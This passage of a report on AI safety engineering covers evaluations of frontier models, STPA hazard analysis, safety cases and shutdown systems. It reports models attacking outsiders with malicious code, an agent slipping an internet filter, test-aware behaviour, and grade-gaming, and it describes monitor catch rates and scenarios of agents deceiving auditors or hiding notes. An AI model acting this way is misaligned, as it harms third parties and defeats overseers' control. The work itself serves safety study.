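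The 13% seems to conflict with AISI's finding that 16 facts made no difference. Timing probably explains this, since AISI's replays started when the model was about to submit the code. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" builds up. If so, a warning is far more effective before a model has settled on a plan, and a supervisor who waits for clear evidence of an attack may be too late to dissuade the model.

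### What better test scores mean

AISI then placed eight models in 100 similar simulated exercises. The table, drawn from the report by Järviniemi and colleagues, shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main explanation found in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
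| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two zeros at the bottom, Opus 5.5's output mostly gave scope or harm as the reason for holding back, while GPT-5.5's mostly gave practical obstacles. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 might overcome those obstacles, and OpenAI's later models did attack more often.

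Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognized that their behavior was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in 2% of its runs, and the newer models did this far more often.

Engineers had already met a simpler form of this problem. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run cleaner during it, which US regulators exposed in 2015. People wrote that program, and investigators could look for it in the code, but a language model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

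Suppose a model recognizes nine tests out of ten and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10% of the runs it believes are real. It will attack in 1% of tests, so the tests understate the danger tenfold. Running more of the same tests would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not correct this bias.

Simulated tests can also overstate how badly a model would behave in reality. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have been more careful on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend taking bad behavior in a simulation seriously. The July incident supports them, because Mythos 5 attacked real people while insisting that they were simulated.

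Anthropic tries to measure this kind of awareness. In audits of Mythos 5.2, a newer model, investigators examined its internal workings and concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts. The figure was 32 to 36% for three slightly older models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how much the awareness changes behavior, or in which direction. A safety engineer would need to know both to correct the test results.

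### Evidence of restraint

Other tests have found little evidence of models working against their overseers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. The same doubt applies to both results, because the models may have recognized that they were being tested, but it would be unreasonable to dismiss every good result for this reason while counting every bad one as evidence.

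Records from outside behavioral tests give some evidence of how common severe cases are. After incidents in which a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the internet during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic searched a large collection of transcripts for others. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found the four known incidents again but no others as serious. This suggests that severe cases were rare, though the evidence is weaker because the reviewer was itself a Claude model.

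Mythos 5 also did not try to avoid being switched off in July. It was pursuing the task it had been given, and it treated the limits on that task and the people in its way as obstacles. This fits the stop-button calculation, which does not assume that the system wants to survive. But the incident does not prove that a machine would resist shutdown, which is a stronger claim.

An engineer from the 1970s would have recognized the barriers that held. A person reviewed the code before accepting it, and a fixed limit on the model's output ended the run regardless of the model's reasoning about its targets. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considered a lack of monitoring the common failure in this and similar incidents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*). A system safety engineer would first have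 asked why the exercise needed the open internet. AISI has since committed to running such tests without open internet access until stronger controls are in place.

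## Trials of hazard analysis and safety cases on advanced AI

Monitoring does little good if nobody stops the machine after the alarm. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and sent questions through it to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

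This fault lay in the arrangements around the model, so no benchmark of the model's skill or honesty would have revealed it. System safety engineers can find such faults in advance with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which they look for unsafe control actions instead of failed parts. They also have a standard way of arguing that a system is safe enough, called a safety case. Alignment researchers began using safety cases in about 2024, and applications of STPA to the most advanced models followed in 2025.

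### Can a company halt its own agent?

For example, a purchasing agent might be able to place 20 orders a minute, and the company's managers want to be sure they can halt it if something goes wrong.

Analysts begin STPA by listing the losses the company can't accept, such as a large sum of money, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the agent keeps placing orders after someone has noticed that they are wrong.

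In the second step, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Here a monitoring program watches the orders and alerts an on-call engineer. The engineer can phone either of two finance managers, and only the managers can suspend the agent's access to the company's accounts.

In the third step, the analysts take each command in the diagram and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command "suspend the agent", the results might look like this:

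| What goes wrong with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The alert reaches an engineer who can't suspend the agent |
| Someone gives it and it does harm | The agent stops halfway through an urgent order for medical supplies |
| It comes too late or in the wrong order | A manager suspends the agent after the suppliers have shipped the goods |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The agent gets its access back when someone restarts the server |

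The fourth step is to work out causal scenarios, which explain why each of these could happen. Suppose the alert arrives at two in the morning. The engineer reads it within minutes and phones the managers, who are asleep. Or, with no signal to show whether the agent has stopped, the engineer assumes that the software has suspended it as designed and goes back to bed. After two and a half hours, the agent has placed 3,000 orders.

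Every part in this example works. The monitor raises the alarm, the engineer answers, and the accounts system carries out orders from the only people authorized to give them. The agent would get the same score on a purchasing benchmark no matter whose number was on the phone list.

Unlike failure modes and effects analysis, STPA does not use probabilities, according to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), a study of both methods for machine learning. Rough numbers can still help identify which scenarios deserve attention. If the engineer answers 95% of night alerts promptly and each of the two managers answers the phone 60% of the time, at least one manager can be reached in 84% of cases (1 − 0.4²). Someone able to act then hears of the problem in about 80% of cases. Letting the engineer suspend the agent directly would raise this to 95%, but would also cause a few more needless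 stops.

### What the trials of STPA found

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA's four steps to an agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent can change code and browse the web, and its makers don't know whether they can trust it. The scenario came from a safety case sketch that Tomek Korbak and colleagues published in January 2025, so Mylius could look for dangers the sketch had left out.

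Mylius gave examples from a list of 18 hazards and worked through one, in which the agent sends secret code out of the company. In one scenario, security staff detect the attempt but lack the authority to overrule research managers who want to finish urgent work. The security staff settle for closer monitoring, and the agent gets the code out.

Other scenarios treat the agent as an opponent. It persuades a human auditor to approve malicious code, or hides notes in ordinary files so it can continue a plan after the company erases its memory. Khlaaf had distinguished safety analysis from threat modeling, which left it unclear whether a hazard analysis could handle an agent that attacks its own safeguards. Mylius handled such an agent by drawing it in the diagram like any other controller.

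The trial is weaker evidence that STPA works better than other methods. Korbak and colleagues had not meant their sketch to be exhaustive, so finding something it lacked was not a demanding test, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same things. Benjamin Hilton, a co-author of the sketch, supervised the project, and John Thomas, a co-author of the STPA handbook, reviewed it. Their involvement is good evidence of contact between the two fields, but it makes the trial less independent.

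In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a typical AI company that uses coding agents internally. They reconstructed its control structure from safety policies, regulations and other public documents, and combined STPA with two related methods. One checks an early description of a system for missing responsibilities. The other examines how everyday variations in people's work can gradually weaken a safeguard, as when reviewers approve code a little faster each month.

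The check for missing responsibilities turned up about 50. The public documents named no one with the authority to pause or restrict an agent, or with responsibility for reporting incidents. They named someone who could widen an agent's use before an audit, but no one who could narrow it again. Carlucci and colleagues stress that the companies may have such people without saying so. They also expect that other analysts would draw the diagram differently and find different hazards.

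Neither trial compared STPA with the expert workshops that AI companies already use. Carlucci and colleagues ruled out older methods such as fault trees by argument, without trying them on the same case. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with a version adapted to machine learning. The adapted version found more hazards because it also covered how developers build the model, but it was more complex and took longer. This comparison is not independent either, since it comes from the paper that introduced the adapted version.

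The best evidence of practical value that Mylius cites is a pilot at Google on the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google estimated that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This was a small effort for a large company, but Google made the estimate in hindsight.

The September incident at OpenAI was an accidental test of Mylius's list and involved two items on it, unauthorized communication channels and a late shutdown. The late shutdown was easy to predict, because anyone who works through the four questions will write "too late" beside every shutdown command. In Mylius's scenario the cause was commercial pressure, whereas the known fault in September was an automatic stop that didn't work.

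In a better test, two teams would analyze the same system for the same number of hours, one using STPA and the other holding a workshop. The company could then check which team had listed the causes of the next year's incidents.

### Safety cases, for aircraft and for AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under Defence Standard 00-56, Britain's Ministry of Defence requires its contractors to make this argument, not just complete a list of prescribed tasks.

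In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork, leaving about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The independent adviser had approved the work without examining it properly.

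Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors. Mylius draws on the review to argue that a hazard analysis should lead to action. An AI company could repeat the Nimrod mistake by writing its safety case after choosing a release date.

Safety cases for advanced AI became a research topic in 2024, when Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments. A developer could argue that its AI cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the AI is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that safety cases have since become more prominent in leading developers' safety policies.

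The argument from inability is the simplest. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model can't help a beginner break into a small company's network:

1. It lists the ways in which a beginner might use the model for this.
2. For each way, it builds test tasks that are easier than a real attack.
3. It shows that the model fails these tasks, even with good tools and expert prompting.
4. It concludes that the model would also fail at the real thing.

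If the model fails all 60 attempts at a task, the developer can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 5%. But at a rate of 5%, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 1%, the success rate would have to be under about 1 in 5,000, and confirming this would take about 15,000 failures in a row. The argument therefore relies heavily on the test tasks being easier than the attack. It also assumes that the model performs as well as it can, which is doubtful if it can recognize a test.

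An argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability no longer holds once the model gains that ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company determined on 7 August that its Astra models might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. A developer in that position has to rely on controls or on the model's good behavior.

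Tests of controls can produce uncomfortable results. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a monitoring test that Anthropic reported in its risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The monitor had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight of them every time, 12 between one and nine times, and 20 never. On average, a single pass therefore caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

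These figures do little to support a claim that the monitor would stop sabotage, but they were published, the opposite of what happened with the Nimrod. An outside team that attacks the system is also a better check than an adviser who signs the report.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* applies safety assurance methods to a safety case about AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and about deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. The case builds on earlier theoretical sketches. Developers can use it as an example of how to organize such an argument, but it does not test whether safety cases prevent accidents.

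### How AI companies stop their models

OpenAI changed its procedures after several of its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

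The rule has a sensible default, because doubt leads to a stop. It also specifies which teams should act, which fills part of the gap that Carlucci and colleagues had found two months earlier. But it lists three teams, so each might wait for another, and an analyst using STPA would want to know who decides if they disagree.

*OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2 September 2026) reported that the company was working on a shutdown that needs no human decision. The agent that got online later that month showed why such a shutdown needs testing. If the alert was of the highest priority, the run lasted five times as long as the 30-minute rule allows.

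In November, OpenAI described a central stop system in *Control Room*. The system covers research models and blocks their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, the software that runs a model checks whether a task still has permission each time the task requests more output. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all such requests until the service recovers.

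This is close to NASA's death by default, but with the sleep state from the 2011 patent instead of self-destruction, because the tasks can resume later. It has the same drawback, since even if Control Room worked 99.9% of the time, every task that depends on it would lose almost nine hours a year.

| | Emergency stop on a factory robot | OpenAI's research models |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Any worker within reach of the button | Three teams of responders, or monitoring software |
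| How fast | About half a second in the earlier example | Up to 30 minutes to decide, then up to 35 seconds |
| Safe state | The arm stands still without power | The model produces no more output |
| If the stop system fails | It must survive any single hardware fault | It blocks output until it recovers |
| Testing | Ten measurements of the stopping time | Simulated attacks on the barriers around the models; the August announcement gives no schedule for testing the stop |

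The whole delay matters, as it does for a robot's safe distance, and the 35 seconds are a small part of it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying, and the responders then have another 30 minutes. An agent could run for an hour after detection even if everyone met their targets. The purchasing agent would place 1,200 orders in that hour, only about 12 of them in the last 35 seconds.

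Blocking a model's output is also a less complete safe state than a robot's. It would have ended the model's questions to the chatbot in September, but it would not by itself stop a program that the agent had already started on another computer. According to Axios, the business software company Salesforce sells a switch that also blocks an agent's credentials, which would help with programs that need them.

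Regular testing matters because a broken stop function can go unnoticed until someone needs it. If a change elsewhere in the software breaks the stop once a year on average, and engineers repair it as soon as a test reveals the fault, then with monthly tests the stop would be out of order about 4% of the time. Weekly tests would cut this to 1% and daily tests to about 0.1%, which is within the range for SIL 2. California's governor signed an order on 18 September telling officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

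Governments may also take part of the decision away from the companies. Constantin reports that the European Union has been able to order a model off its market since August. In the United States, a bill introduced in July would let the secretary of homeland security order the shutdown of a dangerous system, while a rival proposal would leave control over shutdowns with the companies. Any legal order would still have to reach someone who can carry it out.

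### Systems that keep changing

One objection to this work is that hazard analysis works only for stable machines with known hazards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) largely accepts this objection for the traditional methods, which have worked best on systems that behave predictably, don't learn, and fail because a part breaks. A list of hazards for one model may not fit its successor six months later.

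People may not agree on what counts as a loss. A plane crash is clearly one, but *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that harms from AI are often contested and depend on context. It argues for adapting STPA to AI instead of using it unchanged.

The engineers reply that STPA starts from losses and commands, which change less than the model does. Analysts don't have to know how the agent will fail. If the company gives its purchasing agent a new model that can make phone calls, they add a line from the agent to the finance managers on the control diagram and ask whether the agent could talk the managers out of suspending it. They can also trace which earlier conclusions depended on the agent being unable to make calls.

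The reply is convincing for the people and permissions around a model, but less so for the technical routes a capable model might find. An analyst could list "unauthorized communication channels" as a hazard without discovering the gap in OpenAI's filter. Finding such gaps requires people or programs that attack the system, as METR did.

Barrett and colleagues applied STPA only to a simple arrangement with one controller, and left out groups of agents and systems that modify their own training. They did not try to solve alignment, and they consider it an open question whether the framework would work for AI at or above human level. Their research question came from Richard Mallah, who had co-chaired the IEEE committee on superintelligence.

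AI may also help keep the analysis up to date. Mylius suggests that language models could do part of the analysis, since STPA breaks it into small steps that people can check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this kind and identifies new hazards, such as the tool emailing a report before anyone has resolved its errors, or someone tampering with the system's description to steer the results.

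If the model doing the analysis resembles the agent the safeguards are meant to restrain, it might also leave out a weakness that the agent could exploit. A company could have people or an unrelated model repeat part of the analysis and compare the lists of hazards. But human analysts' lists already differ so much that the company couldn't tell from a missing hazard whether the model had hidden it or overlooked it.
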